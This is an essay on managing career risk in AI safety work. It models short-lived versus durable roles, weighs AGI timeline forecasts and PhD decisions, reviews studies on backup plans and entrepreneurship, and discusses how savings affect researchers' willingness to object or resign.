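| Calls, coffees and messages with about a dozen outside contacts | 24 |
| Turning one finished project into a preprint with usable code | 30 |
| Reviewing for one conference | 15 |
| Attending one conference, not counting travel | 35 |
| Total | 104 |

On a $120,000 salary, an hour is worth about $58, so the time spent on the whole list is worth $6,000 a year. With the earlier example's 25% risk and $4,000 of monthly spending, shortening the gap by a month saves $1,000 a year on average. The list would have to eliminate that example's entire six-month gap to break even.

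The 24 hours of calls and messages are a much better investment. They cost about $1,400 and pay for themselves if they shorten the gap by six weeks. They may also lead to a job that uses more of the person's skills, which could be worth more than the time saved. Papers and conferences are easier to justify when they improve the research or when the employer counts them as work, as many employers do.

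Even someone on a short fellowship can manage two hours a month to keep up professional ties, and starting in the first month is best. People are more willing to help an acquaintance who has been in touch about other things than one who writes only when a grant is about to end.

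## Choosing between short-lived, high-impact roles and durable ones

People can also reduce the risk by choosing a job that is less likely to end, but in AI safety that can mean turning down work that seems more important. A year inside a new government office might do more good than a year as a lecturer, but the next change of minister could end the job. How much that risk should count against the job depends mostly on what the person could do afterwards.

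### When the job can't be replaced

In a hypothetical comparison, role A is on a small team whose test results determine whether a company releases a new model, and role B is a permanent university post. A year in role B counts as one unit of impact, and a year in role A counts as three. Role A has an annual hazard rate of 0.4, so it has a 33% chance of ending within a year and lasts two and a half years on average. Role B has an annual hazard rate of 0.05, so it has a 5% chance of ending within a year and lasts 20 years on average.

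If the person never finds similar work again, their expected impact over T years is:

**total impact = r × (1 − e^(−hT)) / h**

Here r is impact per year and h is the hazard rate. Everything after r is the number of years the person can expect to spend in the role before it ends or the T years run out. For role A over three years, that is about 1.75 years, which gives 5.2 units of impact.

| Period | Role A | Role B |
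|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 years | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 9 years | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 20 years | 7.5 | 12.6 |

Role A lasts only two and a half years on average, so it does most of its good early and its expected total never exceeds 7.5 units. Role B's expected total overtakes Role A's just after the ninth year.

### When the person can get back in

Most people who lose a safety job look for another one. If they always find a similar role after an average gap of six months, someone in jobs like A works for two and a half years out of every three and averages 2.5 units a year. Someone in jobs like B works for 20 years out of every 20.5 and averages 0.98. Role A now produces more over any period, and the gap would have to average eight years in both cases for B to catch up in the long run.

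Few people can be sure of finding a similar role after losing one. The next table covers 20 years and varies the chance of doing so after each loss, keeping the average gap at six months for those who succeed.

| Chance of getting back in | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 14.6 | 15.6 |
| 80% | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| 100% | 50.2 | 19.5 |

The two roles are equally valuable if someone leaving role A has about a 55% chance of getting a similar job. A 50% chance is worth about as much to them as role A lasting twice as long. So it is often more useful to ask whether they could get a similar job than how long the current one will last.

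The same offer can therefore suit one person and not another. An experienced research manager can take role A fairly safely, but a recent fellow may not get a second chance. Over 20 years, role A would have to do five times as much good per year as role B to be the better choice if there were no way back, but only 17% more if a way back were guaranteed.

The chance of getting back into the field also depends on why the job ended. If one company closes one team, its rivals may be glad to hire the staff, but if a large donor withdraws, it would be unwise to assume a chance anywhere near 80%.

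### What the model leaves out

The model treats people as equally useful on their first day and in their tenth year. Some work, such as building a research group or earning a regulator's trust, produces results only after someone has spent years in one place. If that takes three years, only 30% of jobs like A last long enough to do any good, compared with 86% of jobs like B. Even someone who always returns to the same kind of role after six months would then average about 0.75 units a year in role A and 0.84 in role B.

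Either kind of role could teach a person more. Someone might learn more in one year close to a company's release decisions than in three years elsewhere, and so do more good in every later job. But someone who takes several short jobs might spend each one learning a new employer's systems.

A prominent job makes someone easier to hire even if it ends badly, provided other employers think that person was not at fault, but a series of eight-month jobs is harder to explain.

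Losing jobs repeatedly is exhausting, which favours role B. Over 20 years, someone in jobs like A would lose about seven of them. Few people with children or a mortgage would put up with that, and those who did might search less hard each time. The model can represent a person who gives up after the third loss only as a lower chance of getting back in.

The figure of three units is also a guess, because nobody can measure how much a year of evaluation work reduces the risk from AI. It is therefore worth checking whether the choice would change if role A were only half as valuable.

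### Where timelines come in

A person's AI timelines affect how many years of each role they should count. Someone who expects AI to take over their kind of work in three years has little reason to care that role B would still exist in fifteen.

The choice is less simple when the number of useful years left is uncertain. For someone who can't get back in and thinks three years and 20 are equally likely, role A averages 6.4 units and role B averages 7.7. Role B is better because its lead in the 20-year case is about twice as big as role A's lead in the three-year case. Role A would be the better choice only if the person were at least 68% confident in the three-year case.

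For someone who can always return to the field, the short-lived, high-impact role is the better choice whether AI timelines are short or long. People who doubt they could find similar work again have the most reason to think hard about timeline forecasts.

### Sprinting or investing first

One first-year university student set out a version of this choice for people who have not started work yet. Sprinting means studying machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment as soon as possible. Investing means staying at university, learning the foundations and perhaps helping to bring other people into the field. The student gave each option a made-up payoff:

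| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 |

If short and long timelines are equally likely, sprinting averages 3.5 and investing averages 25. Even at 80% confidence in short timelines, investing averages 10 and sprinting 4.4. Sprinting is the better choice only when that confidence exceeds about 91%.

Nearly all of this comes from the 50. If X stands for the payoff to investing under medium timelines, the break-even confidence is (X − 2)/(X + 3):

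| Payoff to investing | Confidence in short timelines needed to sprint |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |

A payoff of 50 means that a few more years of preparation make someone 25 times as useful as starting straight away would. That may be true of somebody who goes on to found a new line of research or recruit dozens of others, but it seems much too high for a typical student. If one student in five reaches a payoff of 50 and the rest achieve nothing, the average is 10, and sprinting is the better choice above 62% confidence. The student did tell readers to use their own numbers.

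The 2 is also odd, because it means a sprinter achieves less under medium timelines than under short ones, despite having more years to work. The student's explanation was that sprinters use up their runway without building deep foundations. But a sprinter with some savings left could go back to university when AGI failed to arrive. If going back late still brought a payoff of 30, the break-even confidence would drop from 91% to 80%. Being able to switch back makes sprinting less risky, just as being able to find another job makes role A less risky.

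### The argmax rule and its critics

A rule that circulates on LessWrong tries to turn timelines into a plan. It is known as argmax over AGI timelines, after the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. Its author had noticed newcomers adopting short timelines and dropping everything for projects they lacked the experience to do well. The rule has four steps:

1. Write down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
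2. For each year, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of that date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its year, and work on the plan with the highest result.

The author offered those years only as a default, and with 2027 now weeks away, anyone using the rule today should pick later ones.

The rule makes people write down plans for more than one future, which many would otherwise skip. Its weakness is that people using it judge each plan only in the year the plan was made for. The invented numbers below show how this can go wrong.

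| | AGI in 2028 (30%) | AGI in 2033 (30%) | AGI in 2043 (40%) | Score under the rule | Average over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Middle plan | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Late plan | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The rule chooses the late plan, which has the lowest average of the three. The middle plan does reasonably well no matter when AGI arrives, but that doesn't count under the rule. One critic suggested planning in stages instead, by choosing a strategy for the years up to the first date and choosing again if AGI has not arrived by then.

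Another critic pointed out that someone who imagines being certain of a date has no reason to learn more about it or about their own abilities. The rule therefore undervalues a summer internship that would show a student whether they are good at research, which may well be the most useful thing for a beginner to find out.

Some critics thought the rule would lead too many people to choose the slow route. A few people have made useful contributions in their first year, mostly with a background in machine learning, and several respected senior researchers have only a few years' experience, though newcomers often assume they need many years of training. Those who start early also join a smaller field, and one extra researcher among 300 probably matters more than one among 1,500. One critic argued that if everybody used the rule and did a PhD, the field would produce less research now, but conceded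 that it might also produce fewer weak papers.

The scores can also be too close to act on. Under the rule, someone who would have eight times the impact under long timelines but thinks short ones are seven times as likely would plan for the long ones. The advantage is only about 14%, and the loss of motivation from spending years acting on a future they don't expect could easily outweigh it.

One reader preferred a rule from a different branch of mathematics, which is to explore for the first 37% of the time available and then commit. With 15 years left, that allows five or six years of exploring. Counting the reader's four earlier years as a software engineer would leave only three, and counting a computer science degree too would leave less than one. Because the answer depends so much on which years count, the rule is useful mainly as a reminder to stop exploring eventually.

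### What the forecasters are predicting

All of these methods need a probability, and published forecasts differ by decades. Part of the reason is that forecasters are predicting different events.

Todd cited Jack Clark's estimate from *Automating AI Research* (2026). Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, AI research could be done with no human involvement by a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

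Clark argued that AI development is mostly engineering, in which people make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. AI is already good at much of this. The best score on a test of fixing real software faults rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. METR estimates that in 2022 AI had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 30 seconds. The task length for that success rate had risen to about 12 hours by the time Clark wrote in May, and in November METR reported up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. AI was further behind at improving other models through training, where the best systems achieved about half the gains that human researchers did.

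The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a much broader event. In April and May, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system on sale to the public that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

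The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Clark and the panel probably disagree to some extent, though both could be right. A company might automate its own research in 2028 with a system that is too expensive to sell widely and still can't do an accountant's job. But if automated research sped up AI as much as many people expect, a further 20-year wait would be surprising.

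Both forecasts are hard to trust. Clark says he reached his conclusion reluctantly, but his company benefits if people believe it. The panel seems to underestimate near-term progress. Its experts expected the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo and two co-authors, forecasts a third event, the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles their speed today, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone needs a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which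 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. His co-author Brendan more cautiously gives a 60% chance by January 2030. All three assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

A person needs a forecast of whatever would make their own work stop mattering. Clark's event is probably close to that for someone who runs machine learning experiments. Persuading officials to adopt safety rules could matter even more once AI research is automated, so the panel's later date may be a better guide for someone who does that work.

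Forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A student who reworked their whole career after each change would have done so twice in about a year. It is probably enough to review a plan once or twice a year and favour options that are easy to leave.

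Career stage matters as well as when AGI might arrive. In his interview with Qureshi, Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can influence decisions this year, while a new graduate has much less to offer in the next two years than in the next ten. The official therefore has more reason to take a risky, important job now, and would probably find another job afterwards more easily than the graduate would.

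### Whether short timelines count against a PhD

A PhD is one of the more durable positions open to a junior researcher, since it often comes with several years of pay, but it is slow. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that how well a particular PhD suits the person matters much more to the decision than AGI timelines.

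He started from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users gave a median date of July 2027 for AGI. They also gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If it had not, the chance that a six-year delay would end before AGI was therefore 41/91, or 45%. If work after AGI is worthless, the delay is worthwhile when it makes the person's later work at least 2.2 times as valuable.

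Lawsen thought even this overstated the downside of a PhD, because doing one is more like a first research job than six more years of school. One of his examples was Collin Burns, who had just published a notable paper in the second year of his PhD. Some careers also require the degree, so skipping it rules them out rather than letting someone start them sooner.

One critic replied that a year's work becomes less valuable as the field grows. If the field is still growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrives, a year spent building it now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year spent building it a decade from now. Some research steps must also be done in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve less than ten people working for ten years. The critic suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, perhaps 70% of the field's effort should go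 to the short ones.

Lawsen answered that other effects work in the opposite direction. Just before AGI arrives, researchers will know more about what it looks like, and experienced people will become more valuable as many juniors join the field. He also argued that a PhD takes a person's least productive years away from the field without affecting the later ones. Leaving a PhD is also easier than starting one, although someone who waits for clear proof that AGI is near may leave too late.

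His calculation gives very different answers with current forecasts. On the expert panel's figures, the chance of AGI within six years is under 20%, so a PhD would be worthwhile if it made later work 1.25 times as valuable. For someone who accepts Clark's 60% and believes human research will stop mattering at that point, it would have to make later work at least 2.5 times as valuable. A PhD might well make a person 1.25 times as useful, but 2.5 times seems much less likely. Timelines therefore matter to this choice for people who expect their work to lose its value within a few years. For everyone else, Lawsen's advice to concentrate on fit seems right.

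Some reasons to avoid a PhD have little to do with AGI. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started one in Germany and left, warns that most academic papers have no practical effect, that students often end up unhappy and alone, and that universities lack the computing power for some important work. It calls this shortage a medium-sized problem, because students can still build tests and study smaller models. It also points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

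According to the same essay, a PhD can still be a good choice for someone who has applied unsuccessfully for safety jobs, or who needs several years of steady employment for a visa. A commenter went further and called a PhD the easiest research funding available to anyone without a doctorate, which matters a lot to a fellow whose five-month grant is about to end.

The essay's most useful suggestion is to try a PhD for a while before committing to it. Its author planned from the start to reassess later, and left when that time came. A student who reassesses after a year has risked one year instead of six, and has probably learned enough about research to judge whether the remaining five are worth it.

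### Collin Burns and CAISI

Burns, the PhD student in Lawsen's example, later worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He left Anthropic in April 2026 to lead CAISI but was out of that job within days.

Accounts of what happened differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its AI. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* also says Burns left less than a week after taking office.

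The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department did not say that his time at Anthropic was the reason. Mitchell also corrected an earlier version of the story that said Burns would leave CAISI, so Burns may never have formally held the post.

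On either account, Burns gave up a job at a leading AI company for a post he barely started. How much money he lost is not public. He would normally have lost any unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, seven months before the company's IPO. Federal conflict-of-interest rules might also have required him to sell shares he already owned, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models.

Taking the job may still have been the right choice despite the result. Suppose a researcher's current job produces three units of impact a year, and the researcher thinks a full year running a government testing centre would produce ten. If the appointment ends immediately, the researcher spends six months looking for work and then returns to a job like the old one, producing 1.5 units that year. Accepting has the higher expected impact if the chance of lasting the year is above 18%. If nobody would hire the researcher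 again that year, the chance has to be above 30%.

These figures leave out the six months without pay, which the researcher's household has to cover. They also assume the researcher returns to work similar to the old job, because there is only one CAISI to run.

A candidate can tell little from a job title about how long such a post will last. When Fall resigned in July after three months, a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. Before accepting, a candidate should ask whether the appointment is temporary, who still has to approve it, and whether those people know about every previous employer. It is safest to resign from the old job only after written confirmation that the approvals are complete. Burns's Anthropic job was no secret, but if the Post's account is right, the White House noticed it only after he had left.

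## Does hedging reduce commitment and impact?

Every hedge takes time or money that could have gone into AI safety work, and a comfortable fallback might make a person try less hard. But people may take on more ambitious work when failure won't ruin them, and they may stay in the field longer.

### What hedging could cost the work

The most visible effects of hedging are the time and money it takes. The time estimated earlier for contacts, papers and conferences came to 104 hours a year, or 5% of a 2,080-hour working year. A $24,000 reserve is about the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant, so saving that much instead of donating it could withhold funding from one small research project, though the saver can still donate the money later if nothing goes wrong. 80,000 Hours' article on runway told readers without enough savings to donate less until they had built some up, but not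 to stop entirely, because it is important to keep the habit of giving.

Employers might read hedging as a sign of doubt. A small nonprofit choosing between two researchers may prefer the one who seems sure to stay. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI safety. Employers either can't see most hedges or would take them for ordinary ambition. For example, savings can be kept private, and a public paper helps almost any researcher. A right to return to another job is harder to hide, and a manager may hesitate to give a two-year project to someone who could leave after one year. Agreeing on an end date at the start should remove most of that worry.

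Hedging is also a bigger sacrifice for people who think the next few years matter most. If someone's work will matter for only three more years, a month spent preparing for a job at a bank takes nearly 3% of that time, and they may never need the preparation.

### The backup-plan experiments

*How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (Shin and Milkman, 2016) tested whether merely thinking about a fallback makes people do worse at their main goal. In each of four experiments, participants unscrambled sentences and could earn a small reward for doing well. A randomly chosen group first had to think about what they would do if they missed the reward.

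The first experiment offered students an energy bar, and the backup group thought of other ways to find free food on campus. The next two offered online workers the chance to skip a five-minute task, and the backup group thought of other ways to save five minutes. The last offered people at a university laboratory an extra $1, and the backup group thought of ways to save $1.

| Reward | People in the experiment | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Sentences solved without one | Difference | Effect size |
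|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy bar | 160 | 4.21 | 4.48 | 6% fewer | 0.3 |
| Skipping a task | 119 | 6.67 | 7.23 | 8% fewer | 0.6 |
| Skipping a task, repeated | 368 | 6.80 | 7.14 | 5% fewer | 0.3 |
| Extra $1 | 134 | 2.38 | 3.32 | 28% fewer | 0.5 |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect size of 0.3 means the average person with a backup plan did worse than about 62% of the people without one.

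The two online experiments each had a third group to rule out other explanations. In one, people read about easy ways to save five minutes but did not have to plan anything. In the other, they listed what they might do with five spare minutes. Both groups did about as well as people who went straight to the sentences, so the backup group's lower scores probably weren't due to tiredness or to the reward seeming less valuable. In the $1 experiment, people with a backup plan were not noticeably more distracted, but they said they wanted the dollar less, which accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the difference in scores.

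These results are suggestive but not strong. Several comparisons were only just statistically significant, and the exercise took about ten minutes. Shin and Milkman also surveyed 120 people at a US train station about a goal they were pursuing. About half had a backup plan, and those people reported putting in less effort, but they may have made the plan because they already cared less.

It is hard to know whether a backup plan would make someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe ease off, as it does a student working for an energy bar. Shin and Milkman suspected that a backup plan does less harm when people are sure they want the main goal or find the backup much less attractive. Both conditions probably hold for many safety researchers, for whom a job at a bank would replace the salary but not the work. But Shin and Milkman also thought the harm might be greater for complex goals that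 take months or years, and they tested none of these ideas.

Researchers who studied backup plans expected them to do little harm when success depends on things outside a person's control. Much of the risk to jobs in AI safety is of this kind, since working harder can't stop a donor from withdrawing. But the quality of a safety researcher's work still depends on effort, so a backup plan could make the work worse even if it had no effect on whether the job lasted.

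The type of fallback may matter too. In an additional study, Shin and Milkman found that people became more committed to a goal when they thought of a second way to reach it, but wanted it less when they planned for a different goal. For a researcher on a grant, applying to another safety funder is a second way to reach the same goal, while a bank job would serve a different one. Someone who worries about losing motivation could start with the hedges that would keep them in the field.

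No direct replication of these experiments seems to have been published. The closest work is Napolitano and Freund's *First evidence for the backup plan paradox* (2017), which reports five studies and describes the evidence as mainly correlational. The backup plans it studied were different ways of reaching the same goal, such as having notes for a talk the speaker hoped to give from memory.

In one of the five studies, people online used logic to name shapes, earning 10 cents for each correct answer, or 7 cents if they looked up the name on a crib sheet they had prepared. About half used the sheet at least once. They felt that preparing it had taken more effort than non-users did, although they had not spent longer on it. Napolitano and Freund had planned to compare these participants with a group whose sheet took much more work to prepare, but so many of that group dropped out that the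 comparison was no longer fair.

In another study, which used a simulated negotiation with 204 people, having a backup plan did not by itself hurt performance this time. But people who thought their backup was very useful did worse, because they switched to it more often. An evaluator with a standing offer from a bank could make the same mistake by abandoning a difficult project after one bad month. Deciding in advance when to use the fallback might help. For example, the evaluator could plan to take the bank job only after two funders have said no.

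### When security makes people bolder

80,000 Hours argued that savings can increase a person's long-run impact because the most valuable opportunities will probably involve substantial risk. The best evidence on whether security has this effect comes from people starting businesses.

In *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2022) studied a change in Canadian maternity leave. Mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 could take a year off and still return to their old job. Those who gave birth a day earlier were entitled to about 30 weeks on average. The extra months gave mothers time to try a business idea without losing their job, and one founder called her leave a "security blanket".

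Gottlieb and colleagues compared parents whose first child was born up to 60 days before or after the cut-off for the new leave rules. Few fathers took leave under either the old or the new rules, so a jump in self-employment among fathers would point to some other change at the new year. The researchers therefore subtracted the jump among fathers from the jump among mothers. They found no sign that parents had delayed births to qualify.

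Five years later, the longer leave had raised the share of mothers who got at least half their income from self-employment by 1.9 percentage points. Only 4.2% of the mothers were self-employed, so this was a rise of about 45%, with a plausible range of 11% to 80%. These businesses were more than hobbies, since the increase showed up among those that were incorporated or had paid staff.

The extra founders came mainly from industries where people who leave to start a business and then return tend to take a pay cut, as we would expect if fear of the pay cut had been holding them back. Mothers with longer leave who stayed in employment were no more likely than others to switch industry or move house, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that time away simply makes people want a change.

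The reform also extended the period of partial pay during leave, so money might explain the result. But Quebec already guaranteed 70 weeks of leave, so only the pay changed there, and Gottlieb and colleagues found no clear rise in self-employment. More pay alone was apparently not enough, though it may have been needed for the longer right to return to have an effect. The study therefore supports asking for leave more strongly than it supports building up savings, although anyone on unpaid leave needs savings to live on.

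Money may make more difference to people who have already lost their jobs. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a French reform that let unemployed people keep their benefits when they started a business. The number of firms founded by unemployed people rose from 5,660 to 8,966 a month.

Some people keep the old job while they test the new idea. Steve Wozniak stayed at Hewlett-Packard long after he cofounded Apple. Raffiee and Feng (2014), in *Should I Quit My Day Job?*, used a long-running US survey to examine 2,198 periods of full-time self-employment between 1994 and 2008. In about a fifth of them, the person had started the business while still in paid work. At any given point, these people were a third less likely to give up than those who had gone straight from a job to full-time self-employment. At that lower rate, a business that would otherwise last three years on average would last four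 and a half.

Keeping a day job may not make a given business more likely to survive. People who discovered in their spare time that an idea was poor could drop it before going full-time, so their failures don't appear in the comparison. Raffiee and Feng think this learning explains the difference in survival. People who start part-time might also choose better ideas to begin with. A statistical check found no sign of hidden differences between the groups, but it can't rule them out. A business that lasts longer also isn't necessarily more successful.

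Raffiee and Feng also found that cautious people were less likely than others to go straight into full-time self-employment, but about as likely to start a business part-time. This may be more relevant to AI safety than their other main result. If the same is true of safety work, hedging could bring in capable people who would otherwise never try it.

### How far founders resemble safety researchers

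Founders and safety researchers often give up a secure job for one that may not last, and they may struggle to get back to where they were. Like the Canadian mothers, a professor on leave at an AI company, as Scott Aaronson was, has a job to return to, but a recent fellow may not.

However, a founder who succeeds may become rich, which makes up for some of the risk. A safety researcher at a nonprofit earns roughly the same salary whether the research fails or changes how companies test their models, so security might matter more to the researcher.

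Some safety jobs are also harder to test part-time. A software engineer can spend weekends on a research project or join the AI Safety Camp, but running a government testing centre is a full-time job. Staff at AI companies often need permission for outside work, and confidentiality may prevent them from doing the project they care about most.

Both studies count people who started businesses or stayed in them, but neither measures how much good the businesses did. A hedge might likewise keep more people in AI safety without making their research any better. The study of US medical labs by Tham and colleagues is more relevant because it followed researchers through funding gaps, but it had no data on their savings.

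The evidence that a right to return makes people bolder seems stronger than the evidence that a fallback makes them lazier, because the Canadian study measured careers five years later, while the experiments measured ten minutes of puzzle-solving. But none of this research was on people whose main aim was to help others.

### The break-even cost of a hedge

Hedging takes time away from safety work now, but it can recover some of that time later by shortening the gap between jobs. If someone always finds similar work again, the share of time they spend employed is their average tenure divided by the sum of their average tenure and average gap.

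In a role with an average tenure of 2.5 years, cutting the gap from 12 months to six raises the share of time employed from 71% to 83%. The person could therefore spend up to 14% of their working time on hedging and still do as much safety work overall. The general rule, with everything in years, is:

**break-even share of working time = (old gap − new gap) / (average tenure + old gap)**

| Average tenure | Gap falls from 12 months to 6 | Gap falls from 6 months to 4 |
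|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 11% |
| 2.5 years | 14% | 6% |
| 5 years | 8% | 3% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The upper limit is 14%, or about 300 hours a year, for the 2.5-year role and 2.4%, or about 50 hours a year, for a permanent university post with a 20-year tenure. A person who needs only 50 hours a year to halve the gap should not spend 300.

The limits are lower if the work will matter for only a short time. Someone who has just started a 2.5-year role may keep it for that whole time, or lose it only near the end. In the re-entry model from the previous section, the 14% falls to about 9% if only the next three years count, and to about 3% if only the next year does. Short timelines are a good reason to hedge less, but even with three years left, someone in an insecure role could justify spending a few hours a week on a hedge if it really halved the gap.

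Hedging can help the research more than it helps the person's finances. With a 25% yearly risk of losing the job, the 104 hours spent on contacts, papers and conferences would have to eliminate a six-month gap in employment to break even financially. To break even in research time, they only have to shorten the gap by about two and a half months. The thresholds differ because each month out of work uses up $4,000 of this person's savings, while the project loses a month of research worth about $10,000 at a $120,000 salary.

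Suppose hedging takes 5% of working time and having a fallback also reduces effort by 6%, as in the energy bar experiment. Output while employed then falls by about 11%. That loss is still worth accepting in the 2.5-year role if the hedge halves a 12-month gap, but it is far too large in the 20-year post. If effort fell by 28%, as in the $1 experiment, hedging would be a mistake in both jobs. Laboratory puzzles are a poor guide to the loss over a whole career, but someone who notices they are working much less hard since lining up a fallback has a reason to reconsider it.

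The rule assumes that every hour of hedging replaces an hour of equally useful research. But saving money takes almost no working time once the transfer is automatic, and learning a skill on the job may take none. Evening courses use up rest instead of research time, at least until the person gets tired. The rule's weakest assumption, that hedging halves the gap, is only a guess.

### Taking risks with impact but not with income

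A person may sensibly accept a large risk that their work achieves nothing while refusing a much smaller risk of being unable to pay the rent.

Economists often describe the value of money with a logarithmic function, in which every doubling of income is worth the same amount. Going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 then helps a person as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Suppose someone has an even chance of living on $100,000 or $10,000. The average is $55,000, but the gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain income of

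**√($100,000 × $10,000) ≈ $31,600**

They would give up more than $23,000 of the average to avoid the risk.

The value of impact usually doesn't shrink in this way. If one project slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe, a second project of the same quality probably reduces it by a similar amount. A 50% chance of finishing ten such projects, and otherwise none, is therefore worth about as much to the world as finishing five for certain. When hundreds of researchers take separate gambles, their good and bad luck largely cancels out.

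The case for taking risks has exceptions. If the whole field bets on one research method, its projects will tend to succeed or fail together. Each additional project on the same question may also add less than the last, and some gambles could do harm, such as publishing a result that helps people misuse a model. Someone who controls a large share of the field's money has more reason to be cautious than one researcher choosing a project.

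Hedging lets a person take risks with their impact while limiting the risk to their income. If a promising but insecure safety job offers the even chance of $100,000 or $10,000, and a secure job outside the field pays $40,000, the person would choose the secure job on income alone, because the gamble is worth only $31,600 to them.

Now suppose they can buy insurance that costs $20,000 in the good case and pays them $20,000 in the bad one. They will live on either $80,000 or $30,000. The average is still $55,000, but the gamble is now worth about $49,000 to them, so they take the safety job. The insurance leads someone to do the research without changing its chance of success. Few people can buy insurance on those terms, but savings work similarly by moving money from good years to bad ones.

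Even someone who cares only about impact has a reason to protect their income. A researcher who runs out of money and spends three years in another job to recover loses three years of safety work. 80,000 Hours also warned that losing a job without savings could damage a person's happiness and confidence for a long time, when it might otherwise be a brief setback.

### Whether savings make it easier to object or resign

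A person who stays and objects may lose their income, but one who quits without another job lined up certainly will, and usually has to cover the whole gap without unemployment benefit. Savings should therefore make it easier to resign. They should also make it easier to stay and object, because dismissal is less frightening to someone who can pay the next six months' rent.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the three researchers dismissed in October claimed their treatment would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues who believe the researchers will think speaking up has become riskier. Those without savings have the most to fear, though savings can't repair a damaged reputation.

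Some people have acted on safety concerns even when doing so could cost them a lot of money. Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, and Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

We can't tell from these cases whether savings make dissent more common. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, which may have made it easier to leave, but nobody knows what he would have done without them. News reports also leave out people who wanted to object but kept quiet because of a mortgage or a visa. Since we don't know how many there are, we can't compare how often people with and without savings object.

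Many Anthropic staff can sell more shares on known dates from 15 December, which will offer a partial test. If resignations rise after those dates, money probably affected when people left, but some of those people may have had no safety concerns and just been waiting for the money. It would be more informative to survey staff anonymously about whether money or immigration status had ever stopped them from objecting.

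Employer shares can also discourage dissent until people can sell them. A researcher with $2 million in locked-up shares has a financial reason not to say anything that might lower the price. After selling enough to live on for a few years, the same person risks much less by speaking frankly. This is another reason to sell some shares at the first opportunity.

### Leaving when staying would do more good

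Someone with good outside options may resign too soon. Suppose a researcher at an AI company produces three units of impact a year through ordinary work and also has a 10% chance of improving a company decision, which would add 30 units. Staying for the year produces six units on average. If the researcher resigns, spends six months out of work and then finds a job that produces three units a year, the first year produces 1.5 units. The resignation itself would have to do 4.5 units of good to make up the difference.

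A resignation that draws as much attention as Coxon's might do that much good, but most people who leave get very little attention. The case for staying is also weaker if the researcher has no real chance of influencing decisions, or if their work mainly helps the company appear safer than it is. In the second case, staying could do harm, and even a quiet departure might be better.

Resignations can also change who is left to object. If a bad decision troubles everyone on a safety team of ten, and the five with enough savings to leave resign, the five who remain are those least able to risk their jobs by challenging the next one. The replacements may be less worried about safety, particularly if the company prefers to hire people who won't make trouble. This is a reason to help junior staff build savings and to think twice before resigning.

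But having good alternatives to their current job can also make a person more effective if they stay. A manager who knows that a senior researcher could easily leave has a reason to listen, especially when experienced people are hard to replace. The researcher can also press an objection further because losing the job would not be a disaster.

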